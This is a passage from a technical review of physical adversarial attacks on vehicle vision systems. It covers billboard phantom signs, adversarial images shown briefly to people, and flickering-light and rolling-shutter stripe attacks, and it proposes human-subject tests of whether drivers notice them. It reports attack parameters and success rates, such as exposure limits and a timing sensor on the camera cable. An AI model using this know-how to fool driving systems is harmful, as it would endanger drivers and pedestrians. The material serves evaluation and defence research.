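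"Unnoticed" in such a study thus means "unreported in answer to that question", and the person may still have been aware of something. However, people who report noticing nothing often have little information about the stimulus. Among those who denied noticing the orange or green shape, d′ for its colour was 0.12, equivalent to about 52% correct for someone with no preference for either answer. They did no better than chance at saying which side it had been on. A driver with so little information could hardly identify a false sign or explain to an investigator why the car braked.

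A person who picks the right side may have guessed, and one who picks the wrong side may have seen the line but pressed the wrong key. A tester can therefore use forced choices to estimate how much a group of drivers took in, but not to decide whether a particular driver saw the sign.

### Hazards in a single glance

Experiments with road videos suggest that people can take in a lot from a brief look. In *Rapid Holistic Perception and Evasion of Road Hazards*, Wolfe, Seppelt and colleagues (2020) measured how long a viewer must see a moving road scene to detect a hazard in it, such as a moose running into the road or a load falling from a truck. According to MIT News' *Study measures how fast humans react to road hazards*, 49 people watched short dashcam clips on a screen that matched a driver's view. A white-noise mask appeared before and after each clip.

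In one test, participants pressed a toy brake pedal if they saw a hazard and the accelerator if they did not. In the other, every clip contained a hazard, and participants turned a toy wheel left or right to show how they would avoid it.

| Age group | Viewing time to detect a hazard | Viewing time to choose which way to steer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 25 | 220 ms | 388 ms |
| 55 to 69 | 403 ms | 605 ms |

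These thresholds are clip durations, not reaction times. Participants could respond after the clip had ended, and the experiment did not measure how long it takes to look up from a phone or turn a real wheel. MIT News also does not report what success rate the thresholds correspond to. Each wrong answer lengthened the next clip and each correct one shortened it. With steps of equal size, this procedure would settle at 50% correct, which is chance when there are two options, so the steps were presumably unequal.

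Wolfe, Fridman and colleagues (2017) conclude in *Perceiving the Roadway in the Blink of an Eye* that drivers may begin to understand the road scene within 100 ms, although that is not long enough to drive safely.

Half a second is therefore long enough for some drivers to make sense of what they see. Most of the thresholds are below 500 ms, even though the participants had no view of the road before the clip began and the mask cut short their view afterwards. But these viewers were looking at the screen and searching for hazards, which appeared in about half of the videos. A hazard also tends to be in the car's path, while a phantom in an advertisement is off to the side and unconnected with the traffic. The results show how little viewing time an attentive person needs, but not how often an unsuspecting driver attends to a billboard.

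Drivers can also miss objects they expect to see. Sanocki, Islam and colleagues (2015), in *Rapid scene perception with tragic consequences*, found that people who glance at a traffic scene miss pedestrians and cyclists, especially when the scene is crowded. A test on an empty simulated road could therefore make drivers look more observant than they would be in a city.

### How attack studies support their claims of stealth

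A claim that drivers will miss an attack needs to be tested on people, but some researchers rely on how the attack looks. The Ben-Gurion team supported its claim with tests on cars. The algorithm that placed the sign only predicts where people will look, and that prediction would also need testing.

*bAdvertisement* calls its attack "undetectable to human drivers". The team changed the number 35 in a printed lottery advertisement to 30, and the Mobileye read it as a speed limit. It also read a 50 that was already in the advertisement. The experiments tested the device, not people. The claim is plausible in the sense that a driver would have no reason to suspect a lottery number. But the driver can still see the number, so the attack is not evidence that people miss an image that appears briefly.

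*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2026) includes a test with people. In the attack, sunlight passes through openings in a canopy and casts bright stripes on the road, which lane-detection software mistakes for lane markings. The researchers recruited 60 licensed drivers, 88% of them under 28, and told them the study was about driving videos in different weather. The participants watched recordings of a simulated drive and pressed the space bar whenever something seemed abnormal. Afterwards, the researchers asked the participants whether they had guessed the study's real purpose and excluded those who had.

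Participants failed to flag the stripes in 80% of clear-day trials and 85% of wet-road trials. When the clear-day video had no stripes, they pressed nothing in 86% of trials. Because 80% is close to 86%, the researchers conclude that people find the stripes hard to tell from ordinary light.

If the 20% who responded to the stripes are hits and the 14% who responded to the ordinary video are false alarms, d′ is only 0.24. This comparison is unfair to the viewers because a press counted as a hit only while the stripes were present, but a press at any time in the control video counted as a false alarm. If half of the control presses fell outside a matching interval, the false-alarm rate would be 7% and d′ would be 0.63. The sample is also small. If the 60 people in each condition are treated as separate groups, the 95% interval for the difference between 20% and 14% runs from about −7 to 19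 percentage points.

The instructions make the result hard to apply to drivers. Participants knew to look for abnormalities and had no car to control, so they may have noticed more than a driver would. They may also have reported less than they noticed, because anyone who took the stripes for sunlight had no reason to press the key. The experiment measured how often people flag a pattern as abnormal rather than how often they notice it. The simulated car moved at 8 to 10 km/h, with no other traffic. The stripes were a lasting pattern, so the result cannot be applied to a flash.

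A study by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues concerns drivers' situation awareness, or their grasp of what is happening around them, during physical attacks on automated driving. Shah (2023) describes the aim of *Adversary ML Resilience in Autonomous Driving Through Human Centered Perception Mechanisms* as investigating how different attacks affect human perception and decisions. The paper belongs with the work that tests people, but Shah's description gives no results or display times.

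The claim that a brief phantom is hidden from drivers depends on how the share of drivers who notice it changes with its duration. Neither the Ben-Gurion team's duration tests nor the shadow study measured this.

### A surprise-trial procedure

The missing experiment is a driving-simulator test in which each person encounters a phantom only once. The tester would recruit licensed drivers across a wide range of ages, because older viewers needed nearly twice as long to detect a hazard in the road videos. The tester would also check eyesight, because a driver without their glasses could miss a sign for that reason alone. *Seeing the truck, but missing the cyclist* tests whether blur lengthens the viewing time people need to detect road hazards.

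Participants need a believable cover story that does not mention signs or billboards, such as a comparison of driving in different weather. An ethics committee should approve the deception, and the tester should explain it to participants afterwards. The tester should exclude people who have read about phantom attacks or taken part in similar experiments.

The route should pass several animated billboards before the one that shows the phantom, so that the screen doesn't surprise the driver. Each billboard should have a realistic size and position, and its advertisements should contain ordinary cuts and movement. The phantom's brightness relative to its surroundings also has to match that of a real billboard, since a simulator's projector may be much dimmer than a roadside LED screen. A photodiode can confirm how long the phantom was visible, as in the test of the car.

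What people look for affects what they notice. In one of Nartker and colleagues' experiments, 29% of people missed an extra shape when it was in the colour they were following, compared with 87% when it was in the other colour. A driver searching for road signs may therefore notice a false stop sign more readily than one watching the brake lights ahead. The tester should choose a normal driving task, keep it the same for everyone and describe it in the report. People who drive themselves and people who supervise an assistance feature should form separate groups because their attention to the road may differ.

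The tester randomly assigns each person to one duration, for example 50, 100, 200, 400, 800 or 1,600 ms. The car's position triggers the phantom, so everyone is equally far from the screen when it appears. The simulated car must not brake or warn in response to it. A sudden stop would prompt the driver to look for a cause, so the experiment would measure how well people reconstruct an event after an alarm. That ability is also worth testing, with different participants.

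A control group sees the unaltered advertisement, as in the blank trials of the car test. The experiment can also include a group that sees a plain patch instead of the sign. Both groups answer the same questions as the other participants.

Within a few seconds of passing the billboard, the simulator pauses and the questions begin. They start out general and become more specific, because each one reveals something about the answer:

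- Did anything unusual happen during the last part of the drive?
- Did you notice anything unusual on a billboard?
- How confident are you in that answer, from 0 to 3?
- One of these four signs may have appeared on the last billboard. Which one was it? Guess if you are not sure.
- In which corner of the screen was it?

The tester should randomly vary the sign and the corner where it appears, so that a general preference for answering "stop sign" or "upper left" isn't mistaken for perception. The tester must also decide in advance what counts as noticing, and whoever scores the answers should not know which drive the person had. A useful report gives at least the share of people who mention the phantom unprompted and the share who report it when asked about billboards. The forced choices then show whether the people who denied seeing it had, as a group, taken in anything about it.

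An eye tracker records whether the driver was looking at the billboard while the phantom was visible. Without it, researchers cannot distinguish a driver who never looked at the billboard from one who looked straight at the phantom and failed to notice it. Moving the billboard closer to the centre of the driver's view may help the first driver notice the phantom but would do little for the second. The recording can also show whether the flash drew the driver's eyes.

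After the surprise trial, the tester can tell the participants about the phantom and ask them to look for it on further drives. These trials measure detection and recognition, and show how much of the result was due to inattention and how much to the image being barely visible. Some researchers exclude anyone who misses the object even when looking for it, but a study of road safety should keep those participants in the main result because people like them also drive on real roads.

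### The cost of one trial per person

A laboratory threshold can take as few as 40 trials with one viewer. In a surprise test, 40 trials require 40 people. If a share p of n people notice the phantom, the 95% interval is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If 20 of 40 drivers notice, p is 0.5 and the interval runs from roughly 35% to 65%, so the tester could not say whether a third or two thirds of drivers would notice. The table shows what greater precision requires in a study with six durations and one control group.

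| People per group | 95% interval if half notice | Highest rate compatible with no noticers (95% confidence) | People in seven groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28% to 72% | 14% | 140 |
| 40 | 35% to 65% | 7% | 280 |
| 100 | 40% to 60% | 3% | 700 |
| 400 | 45% to 55% | 0.7% | 2,800 |

At 45 minutes per person, even the 280-person study would occupy a simulator for 210 hours. Each study must also recruit more people than the table lists, because some will feel sick, guess the purpose or have technical problems. Wood and Simons excluded between 41% and 51% of their participants, mostly for counting badly, although supervised sessions should lead to fewer exclusions.

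Detecting small differences between durations takes even more people. A tester would need about 550 people at each duration to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 41% to 49%, which was the difference between 1.5 and 5 seconds in Wood and Simons' second experiment. To support a claim of "less than 1%", which takes 299 trials without a response for a car, the tester would need 299 people with no reports among them.

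An online test can reduce the cost. Participants would watch footage from a driver's seat while doing a demanding task, such as counting the cars that change lanes, and would be shown one phantom in an advertisement. The tester cannot control the brightness of their screens or the timing of each frame, so the test would only show roughly the duration at which more people begin to notice the phantom. The simulator study could then test two or three durations in that range, with 100 or more people at each.

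## Comparing people and machines on the same brief images

A car test measures the share of flashes that a driving system responds to, and a surprise test measures the share of drivers who notice them. To combine the two results, a tester needs matching conditions. Psychologists and computer scientists have worked on this problem by briefly showing people photographs of animals and household objects and giving the same files to neural networks, the kind of model used in object detectors.

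### What makes a comparison fair

People and networks should see the same images and choose from the same answers. The answers are harder to match, because a person calls a picture "dog" while many networks choose from 1,000 categories that include 120 dog breeds. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) translated the answers of over 500 networks into the 12 categories that 50 people had chosen from. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, instead replaced the last layer of each network with one for their eight categories and retrained it.

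Whether people or machines score higher can depend on the answer options. Kul and Wills (2026), in *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, used the same photos in two tasks and showed people each photo for 50 ms. With nine labels to choose from, people were right 86% of the time, and CoCa, a network trained on captioned pictures, was right 92% of the time. When people had to type a name and CoCa had to choose from 1,000 labels, people's score fell to 71% and CoCa's to 70%. Different people did the two tasks, but that is unlikely to explain why CoCa's lead disappeared.

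How networks compare with people also depends on the networks' training. Dodge and Karam showed eight people blurred and noisy pictures for 100 ms. The people did much better than networks tuned only on clean pictures, but networks also tuned on distorted ones came close to them at most levels of distortion. Dodge and Karam say the 100 ms limit tests only the early stages of vision. This claim is too strong because each picture was followed by a small cross instead of a patterned mask, so people could keep processing the picture after it disappeared.

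Researchers limit viewing time to make people's visual processing more like a network's. A brief, masked picture leaves no time for eye movements and little for feedback between brain areas, both of which simple networks lack. But a network given a still image receives every pixel at full strength and takes as long as its calculations require. Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) point out in *How hard are computer vision datasets?* that most networks have no direct counterpart to viewing time. Some networks process an image in repeated cycles, but it is unclear whether the number of cycles is the right counterpart.

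Some researchers limit the machine's computation instead. In *SATBench*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2022) had 148 people name objects when they heard a beep, 500 to 1,500 ms after the picture appeared, and compared them with networks that can answer after different amounts of computation. The beep limited how long people had to respond, but the picture stayed on the screen until they answered. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026) compares people's reaction times with the number of reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model generates while working out an answer. It calls an answer without such reasoning the closest analogue to a brief look, although the model still receives the whole picture.

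| Comparison | What limits the person | What limits the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Kul and Wills | 50 or 200 ms of viewing, then a mask | Nothing beyond the network's design |
| Subramanian and colleagues | Time to respond | Amount of computation |
| *Do vision-language models search like humans?* | Nothing, since the display stays until the answer | Whether the model may reason before it answers |
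| A flash shown to a driver and a car | Duration of the flash | Duration of the flash, as the camera records it |

The same quantity limits both people and machines only in the last row. A tester can show an object detector still pictures of phantoms to find out whether it labels them as signs. To measure how long a phantom sign must stay on a billboard to be labeled as one, the tester has to include the camera in the test.

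### Altered photos that sway people

An adversarial image is usually a photo with small changes, called a perturbation, that make a network misclassify it. A perturbation designed for one network often fools others. In an early experiment, reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether such perturbations also affect people who see an image only briefly.

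Thirty-eight people saw photos for 63 ms, or 71 ms in some sessions, followed by ten high-contrast random patterns lasting 20 ms each. They then chose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. The perturbations, designed to fool ten networks at once, pushed each photo towards the wrong answer. They changed each pixel's brightness by up to 32 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, which is visible but generally not enough to change what an unhurried viewer would call the animal or vegetable.

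Any visible disturbance could make a brief photo harder to recognise, so the team also tested the same perturbations flipped upside down. Flipping keeps the visual statistics almost the same, but the perturbation no longer lines up with the photo. On two networks not used to design the perturbations, the original versions succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, while the flipped ones changed the answer for fewer than 1.5% of photos.

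Another control used photos for which both answers were wrong. For example, viewers had to choose between cat and dog for a photo of an aeroplane altered to look more like a dog to a network. If the perturbation only degraded the photo, people would pick each answer half the time. In all three groups of photos, they picked the answer the perturbation favoured more than half the time. This bias was clear in quick answers but not statistically reliable in the slowest third of answers.

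Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. People's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher (95% interval) with the original perturbations than with the flipped ones. Cohen's d, which divides a difference between averages by the spread of the scores, was 0.66, a medium-sized effect. In 61 of the 91 combinations of person and task, the person was less accurate with the original perturbation. The analysis treats these combinations as separate results, although they come from only 38 people, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

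Elsayed and colleagues concluded that their images fool people who are short of time but not people with unlimited time, but later work suggests that the images can affect both groups. When 50 other people did the cat-or-dog task without a time limit, they misclassified 13.5% of photos with the original perturbation and 8.9% of those with the flipped one. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that part of the original effect may have come from perturbations that covered useful parts of the animal.

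They therefore ran three more experiments, each with almost 400 people online, using weaker perturbations of 2 to 16 brightness levels. Participants saw two altered versions of one photo side by side for as long as they liked and chose, for example, the more cat-like one. Each experiment used a different kind of pair:

- One version made the photo look more like its own category to a network, and the other made it look less so. People chose the first 53% to 55% of the time. They might simply have preferred a sharper picture.
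- One version pushed the photo towards a wrong category, and the other had the same perturbation flipped left to right. People chose the first 55% to 57% of the time. The flip controls for the perturbation's strength, but not for how visible it is against that particular photo.
- The two versions pushed the photo towards different wrong categories. People's choices agreed with the networks' 55% to 57% of the time and changed with the question. Visible damage alone can't explain this, because the pair stayed the same when the question changed.

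These ranges are 95% intervals for the average over all strengths. With the weakest perturbation in the last experiment, people chose the answer the perturbation favoured on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network not used to design it. If the perturbation determined some choices and the rest were guesses, it determined about 4% of the human choices and 71% of the network's.

People and networks share some sensitivity to adversarial patterns, but the effect on people is small. It also doesn't require a brief display, so we can learn little from the experiments about how display time affects people. Elsayed and colleagues used only display times of 63 and 71 ms, too narrow a range to show how the effect changes with duration.

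Phantoms pose a different problem, because a network or person that labels a phantom stop sign "stop sign" has identified the picture correctly. The car's mistake is to treat the picture as a real sign. None of these experiments tested whether people could tell a real object from a picture. A tester could briefly show drivers a mixture of real signs and signs on a screen, then ask which kind they had seen. If people confused the two at short durations, a brief phantom could fool the driver as well as the car.

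### People and networks on the same ten-way task

Kul and Wills used 600 unaltered photos of ten household objects from ObjectNet, a collection that shows objects at odd angles and in unusual places. Twenty-five people saw each photo twice, once for 50 ms and once for 200 ms, with a mask after each viewing. They then pressed a key to choose one of the ten object names. The researchers restricted the networks to the same ten categories.

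People were right 86% of the time at 50 ms and 92% at 200 ms. CoCa matched them at 200 ms and did slightly better at 50 ms, although the evidence for that difference was weak. Two vision transformers, networks that process an image as a set of patches, were roughly level with people at 50 ms. Older convolutional networks, which scan the image with small filters, did worse than people at 200 ms. The paper's results section reports that people did better than all of these networks at 50 ms, but its discussion describes all but one of them as comparable to people.

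The choice of objects affects these totals. Kul and Wills selected three objects that are easy for convolutional networks, four of moderate difficulty and three hard ones. The networks did well on drills, plungers and safety pins but much worse than people on plates, vases and baskets. With more drills and fewer plates, the same networks would have scored higher. An average over household objects is therefore weak evidence of how people and networks would compare on stop signs.

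Kul and Wills used Cohen's kappa to measure whether people and networks gave the same answers. Kappa is 0 when two observers agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. In a larger experiment, 398 people chose among nine objects after 50 ms. Kappa between people and the three best networks ranged from 0.77 to 0.82, which appears to be strong evidence that people and these networks see alike.

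Most of that agreement comes from being right. Suppose that a person is right 86% of the time and CoCa 92%, with no connection between their mistakes. Both are right on 79.1% of trials, and they happen to give the same wrong answer on about 0.1%, assuming that each spreads its mistakes evenly over the other eight labels. Chance agreement with nine equally common labels is 11.1%, so

κ = (0.793 − 0.111)/(1 − 0.111) = 0.77

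This leaves at most 0.05 for CoCa that could reflect shared difficulties or mistakes. Kul and Wills caution that high accuracy raises agreement. They also found that when people and networks both misidentified a photo, their wrong answers often differed, especially in the free-naming task, where people could type anything.

People and machines can be expected to give a phantom the same label, but their agreement doesn't show that the car is safe. If a driver and an object detector both recognise a stop sign in an advertisement, the car may still brake. Testers need to know how often the car responds to a phantom that the driver doesn't notice, which comparing labels doesn't measure.

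### Minimum viewing time

Some pictures take longer to recognise than others, so a comparison at one duration depends on which pictures the researchers chose. Mayo and colleagues measured a recognition threshold for each image, which they call its minimum viewing time. This is the shortest display, followed by a mask, at which at least half of viewers choose the right name from a list of 50. Guessing gives 2% correct, so 50% correct is close to the halfway point of the psychometric function.

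Mayo and colleagues collected 200,382 judgments of 4,771 photos from people online. Each photo appeared for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 ms, or for 10 seconds, and seven people saw it at each duration. Nobody saw the same photo twice. A laboratory test with 12 people and 200 of the photos gave similar results, except that accuracy at 17 ms was half as high as online. They attribute this to slow home monitors, some of which show a 17 ms image for nearly twice as long.

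Seven people per duration is too few to classify a single photo with confidence. If 30% of all viewers can recognise it at 50 ms, there is a 13% chance that at least four of the seven will, which would set its minimum viewing time at 50 ms or less. The measure is more useful for groups of photos.

Mayo and colleagues found that nearly 90% of the photos in two standard collections are easy for people. Most networks did well on the easy photos and much worse on the hard ones, so a network's overall score on such a collection exaggerates how well it would do on difficult images. People in the laboratory identified even the hardest photos almost perfectly when they had 10 seconds to look.

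The amount of detail in a picture can change the viewing time needed to recognise it by far more than the differences between 50 and 200 ms in these experiments. Benoni, Harari and Ullman (2020), in *What Takes the Brain so Long*, tested 445 students with whole objects and with minimal images, which are fragments that become unrecognisable if made even slightly smaller or coarser. All results in the table come from displays followed by a mask.

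| Display time | Whole objects named correctly | Minimal images named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 73% | 0% |
| 200 ms | 99% | 18% |
| 500 ms | Not tested | 45% |
| 2,000 ms | Not tested | 60% |

With unlimited time, people named 69% of the minimal images, about the same share as they named of the whole objects after 50 ms. A driver may likewise see too little detail in a distant or partly covered phantom to identify it in half a second, even if a nearby one is obvious at 50 ms. The camera loses detail too, so a tester has to measure the driver and the car at the same distance.

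Mayo and colleagues tested only household objects, cropped so that viewers didn't have to search for them. The times they measured don't apply to road signs, but a tester could use the same method to rank candidate phantoms by difficulty before choosing some for the simulator. The team estimates that measuring a few hundred images online costs hundreds of dollars.

### Computing the gap

At each duration, a tester wants to know how often the car is fooled while the driver misses the image. If the two events are independent, the probability is

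G(d) = M(d) × (1 − H(d))

- d is the duration of the phantom.
- M(d) is the share of trials in which the car gives the stated response, such as braking.
- H(d) is the share of drivers who notice the phantom itself, before any braking alerts them.
- G(d) is the gap, the share of encounters in which the car responds and the driver has not noticed the phantom.

In an invented example, a 400 ms phantom makes a car brake in 90% of trials, and 95% of laboratory viewers who are looking for the sign recognise it. With H = 0.95, the gap is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, or about one encounter in 22. If only 30% of busy drivers in a simulator notice the same phantom, the gap is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, or almost two encounters in three. The car and the phantom are the same in both calculations, so the difference in apparent danger comes entirely from the choice of human measure.

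The choice also affects which duration looks most dangerous. The next table extends the example, again with invented figures.

| Duration | Car brakes (M) | Laboratory viewers recognise it | Drivers notice it | Gap with laboratory figure | Gap with driving figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 100 ms | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| 200 ms | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
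| 400 ms | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| 800 ms | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.52 |

With the laboratory figures, the gap is largest at 100 to 200 ms and has almost closed by 800 ms. With the driving figures, it is largest at 400 ms and still above one half at 800 ms. If the share of drivers who notice the phantom levels off well below 100%, as happened with the unexpected cross in Wood and Simons' experiments, the gap may never close, which would give an attacker little reason to keep the phantom brief.

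In the Ben-Gurion team's Tesla test, M was close to 1 for signs shown for longer than 416 ms, so the gap is roughly 1 − H. H was not measured, so the gap could be anywhere from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

The independence assumption is sometimes wrong. Mayo and colleagues found that photos people take longer to recognise are also harder for networks, and glare or distance could likewise make a phantom harder for both the driver and the car to detect. Suppose half of the encounters involve a bright phantom, with M = 0.9 and H = 0.6, and half a dim one, with M = 0.3 and H = 0.2. The gaps are 0.36 and 0.24, so the average is 0.30. A tester who first averaged M to 0.6 and H to 0.4 would get 0.36, which is too high. It is better to calculate the gap separately for each image, distance and lighting condition, then weight the average by how common each condition is.

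Even if the connection between the two is unknown, the gap must be at least M − H, or zero if that difference is negative, and at most the smaller of M and 1 − H. In the 400 ms example, the gap is between 0.60 and 0.70 with the driving figure and between 0 and 0.05 with the laboratory figure. The independence assumption matters most when both rates are near one half. With M = H = 0.5, the formula gives 0.25, but the true gap could be anything from 0 to 0.5.

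Sampling error can matter more. If the tester gets M = 0.9 from 40 flashes and H = 0.3 from 40 drivers, the gap of 0.63 has a 95% interval of about ±0.14. Using 400 flashes narrows the interval only to ±0.13, because most of the uncertainty comes from the drivers. Using 160 drivers with the original 40 flashes narrows it to ±0.09.

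## Flickering and pulsed light

Some attacks use a lamp that flashes so fast that it looks steady. The eye averages these pulses, but a camera records only the light that arrives during each exposure, so its image of the lamp can differ greatly from what a person sees. Display time, the measure used for a phantom on a billboard, is of little use here because each pulse may last less than a millisecond while the lamp stays on for hours.

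Suppose a lamp flickers 100 times a second and is lit for 2 ms of every 10 ms cycle. A person who cannot see the flicker sees a steady light at a fifth of the peak brightness. A camera with a 1 ms exposure records five times the average brightness if the exposure falls entirely within a pulse, and nothing from the lamp if it falls between pulses.

Three quantities describe such a light:

- Frequency is the number of cycles per second, in hertz (Hz).
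- Duty cycle is the share of each cycle during which the lamp is lit, here 20%.
- Modulation depth is (L_max − L_min)/(L_max + L_min), where L_max and L_min are the highest and lowest luminance in the cycle. It is 1 for a lamp that goes fully dark between pulses and 0 for a steady one.

### The flicker fusion threshold

The smallest modulation depth at which a viewer can tell a flickering light from a steady one depends on the flicker's frequency. Above roughly 10 or 20 Hz, faster flicker must be deeper to be seen, until even a lamp that goes fully dark between flashes looks steady. The frequency at which this happens is the flicker fusion threshold.

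The threshold depends on the viewing conditions. Over a wide range it rises in proportion to the logarithm of the luminance, a relation known as the Ferry–Porter law:

F = a log₁₀ L + b

Here F is the threshold in hertz, L is the luminance, and a and b are constants for a given viewer and image. To use invented figures, if a is 10 Hz and the threshold is 40 Hz at 10 cd/m², it is 50 Hz at 100 cd/m² and 60 Hz at 1,000 cd/m². The threshold also rises with the size of the light. For large, bright lights, the threshold is higher away from the centre of view, which is why some people notice a flickering ceiling lamp only when they look elsewhere. Testing with a small, dim light viewed directly therefore underestimates the threshold for a large, bright roadside sign.

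The shape of the pulses also affects whether flicker is visible. Close to the fusion threshold, viewers respond mainly to the component of the light at the flicker frequency. For a lamp that goes fully dark between pulses and has duty cycle D, the strength of this component relative to the average light is 2 sin(πD)/(πD), which is 1.27 when the lamp is lit half the time and 1.97 when it is lit a tenth of the time. Short, bright pulses are therefore easier to see as flicker than long ones with the same average brightness, although the modulation depth is 1 in both cases.

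### Why 90 Hz is not a safe limit

Some attack studies treat the fusion threshold as a fixed property of the eye. In *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) put the limit of human perception at 50 to 90 Hz and conclude that faster flicker is invisible. That range comes mostly from viewers looking at simple lights or pictures.

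In *Humans perceive flicker artifacts at 500 Hz*, Davis, Hsieh and Lee (2015) found that viewers saw artifacts at over 500 Hz when the display contained sharp edges. This refutes a general limit of 90 Hz. The experiment used a display, not a printed sign under a flickering lamp, so 500 Hz is not a threshold for the attacks described here.

Eye movements can reveal even faster flicker. When the gaze jumps, the image of a flickering lamp sweeps across the retina, and each pulse lands in a different spot. The viewer may see a row of separate lights, called a phantom array (unrelated to the projected objects also called phantoms). Drivers sometimes see one when they glance past another car's LED tail lights at night.

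If the eye turns at v degrees per second and the lamp flickers at f hertz, successive images are v/f degrees apart. A large eye movement can reach 400 degrees per second, which separates the images by 4 degrees at 100 Hz and 0.4 degrees at 1,000 Hz. At a distance of 20 m, 0.4 degrees is 14 cm. A lamp a few centimetres wide would still appear as separate dots, but the images of a 75 cm sign would overlap and blur. Eye movements may therefore reveal the attacker's lamp even when the flicker on the sign is not visible.

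People make several such eye movements every second, and drivers also turn their heads. A test in which viewers stare at a fixed point leaves out the movements most likely to make fast flicker visible.

### How a rolling shutter makes stripes

Many cameras, including those in some cars, have a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of an image one after another. If the light changes during the frame, some rows receive more light than others, and the image shows horizontal stripes. A global shutter exposes all rows at once, so flicker changes the brightness of the whole frame instead.

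Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Perturbations*, describe the effect with a simple model. The brightness of a pixel in row y is

I(x, y) = I_amb(x, y) + I_sig(x, y) g(y)

g(y) = (1/t_e) ∫ f(t) dt, from t_y to t_y + t_e

- I_amb is the image under ambient light alone.
- I_sig is the image under the flickering lamp alone, at full power.
- f(t) is the lamp's output at time t, between 0 and 1.
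- t_y is the moment when the exposure of row y begins, and t_e is the exposure time.
- g(y) is the lamp's average output while row y is exposed.

The lamp lights the whole object evenly at every moment. The stripes come from differences in g(y) between rows, so they exist only in the camera's image.

A long exposure averages out these differences. If the lamp's output follows a sine wave of frequency f, an exposure of length t_e reduces the contrast of the stripes by a factor of |sin(πft_e)/(πft_e)|. At 100 Hz, a 1 ms exposure preserves 98% of the contrast and a 4 ms exposure preserves 76%. A 10 ms exposure covers exactly one cycle and removes the stripes.

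Guo and colleagues used a camera with 1,088 rows that start exposing 30 microseconds apart, so the last row starts almost 33 ms after the first. With a 1 ms exposure, about 33 rows are exposed at any instant. With a 4 ms exposure, the number is about 133, which is more than the height of a small, distant sign in the image, so the sign's rows all record nearly the same mixture of light. Row timing also affects how the camera records single flashes, so the earlier formulas for the chance of catching a flash apply to the rows that contain the sign, not to the whole frame.

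### What the stripe studies found

Sayles and colleagues lit household objects with coloured LEDs and photographed them with a smartphone. They tried to make ResNet-101, a widely used image classifier, give each photo a particular wrong label. In the main physical test, the classifier labelled a coffee mug "perfume" in 84% of 167 photos taken from various angles at an exposure of 1/2000 s, and in 72% of 194 photos at 1/750 s. The attack stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250 s.

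Stripes can imitate only some objects, so the team picked target labels that the classifier already tended to produce under striped light. Even so, the success rate in simulation ranged from 99% for a mug labelled as perfume to 35% for a rifle labelled as binoculars.

Bright ambient light weakened the effect, so the team expects attacks in dim or controlled indoor light. But cameras usually lengthen their exposure in dim light, which also weakens the effect. A camera with automatic exposure may therefore be harder to fool than one fixed at 1/2000 s.

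Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021), in *They See Me Rollin'*, aimed a modulated laser at the lens instead of lighting an object. They reproduced the stripes on seven cameras, from cheap household models to semi-professional surveillance cameras. In a larger evaluation, partly simulated on recorded driving and surveillance video, the most effective settings hid up to 75% of the objects that detectors would otherwise find. The attacker in this study cannot see the camera's picture, so the stripes fall in random places rather than on a chosen pedestrian.

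A traffic sign is a harder target because a car may ignore a label that changes from frame to frame. Stripes drift up or down the picture unless the light pattern repeats in step with the camera's frames. The sign also moves and grows in the picture as the car approaches, so a pattern that stays still in the frame still changes on the sign.

Guo and colleagues built two systems that adjust for both effects and tested them on a real road, with a car moving at about 10 km/h towards a stop sign. One system needed no access to the car but could not control which wrong label appeared. The other could control the label but required a sensor attached to the camera's power cable. The car carried a camera from the reference design for Apollo, Baidu's driving software, but the researchers supplied their own sign classifier, so the test did not involve a production recognition system.

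| Light on the stop sign | Frames with any wrong label | Frames with the main wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Random stripes | Almost none | Almost none |
| Designed stripes without timing control | 54.5% | 22.4% |
| Timed stripes, no access to the car | 81.5% | About 50% |
| Timed stripes, sensor on the camera cable | At least 89.5% in every run | 83.2% |

The first three rows and the last figure in the table are averages over runs. The averages for the timed systems come from tests in which the researchers knew the classifier's internal design. In the best runs, the two timed systems produced the same wrong label in over 94% and 97% of frames.

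If a car accepts a label after six identical results in a row and frames are independent, the chance that six given frames all show the main wrong label is 0.224⁶, or about one in 8,000, with untimed stripes. With the cable sensor it is 0.832⁶, or about one in three. However, sign memory may counter the attack. The camera could read the sign from 32 m down to 10 m, which at 10 km/h takes about eight seconds, or some 240 frames. In the median run without access to the car, 3.2% of frames, or about eight, still had the correct label. A car that can store a stop sign after such a short detection would retain it despite the wrong labels in other frames.

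In a laboratory model of the road, the targeted attack worked at all distances with exposures of 1/750 s or less, but never at 1/250 s. Guo and colleagues argue that cars need exposures under 1/500 s to avoid motion blur, which would leave them vulnerable by day. But the attack weakened as ambient light increased, and the researchers suggest that an attacker might have to avoid direct sunlight.

The evidence that people cannot see these attacks is much thinner than the evidence that cameras can:

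| Study | Basis for the claim of stealth |
|---|---|
| Sayles and colleagues | Inferred from the speed of the flicker, which they say makes the pattern invisible "by design" |
| Köhler and colleagues | Measured with image-distortion metrics, which concern detection by software |
| Guo and colleagues | Inferred from the 50 to 90 Hz limit, with a study of human awareness left to future work |

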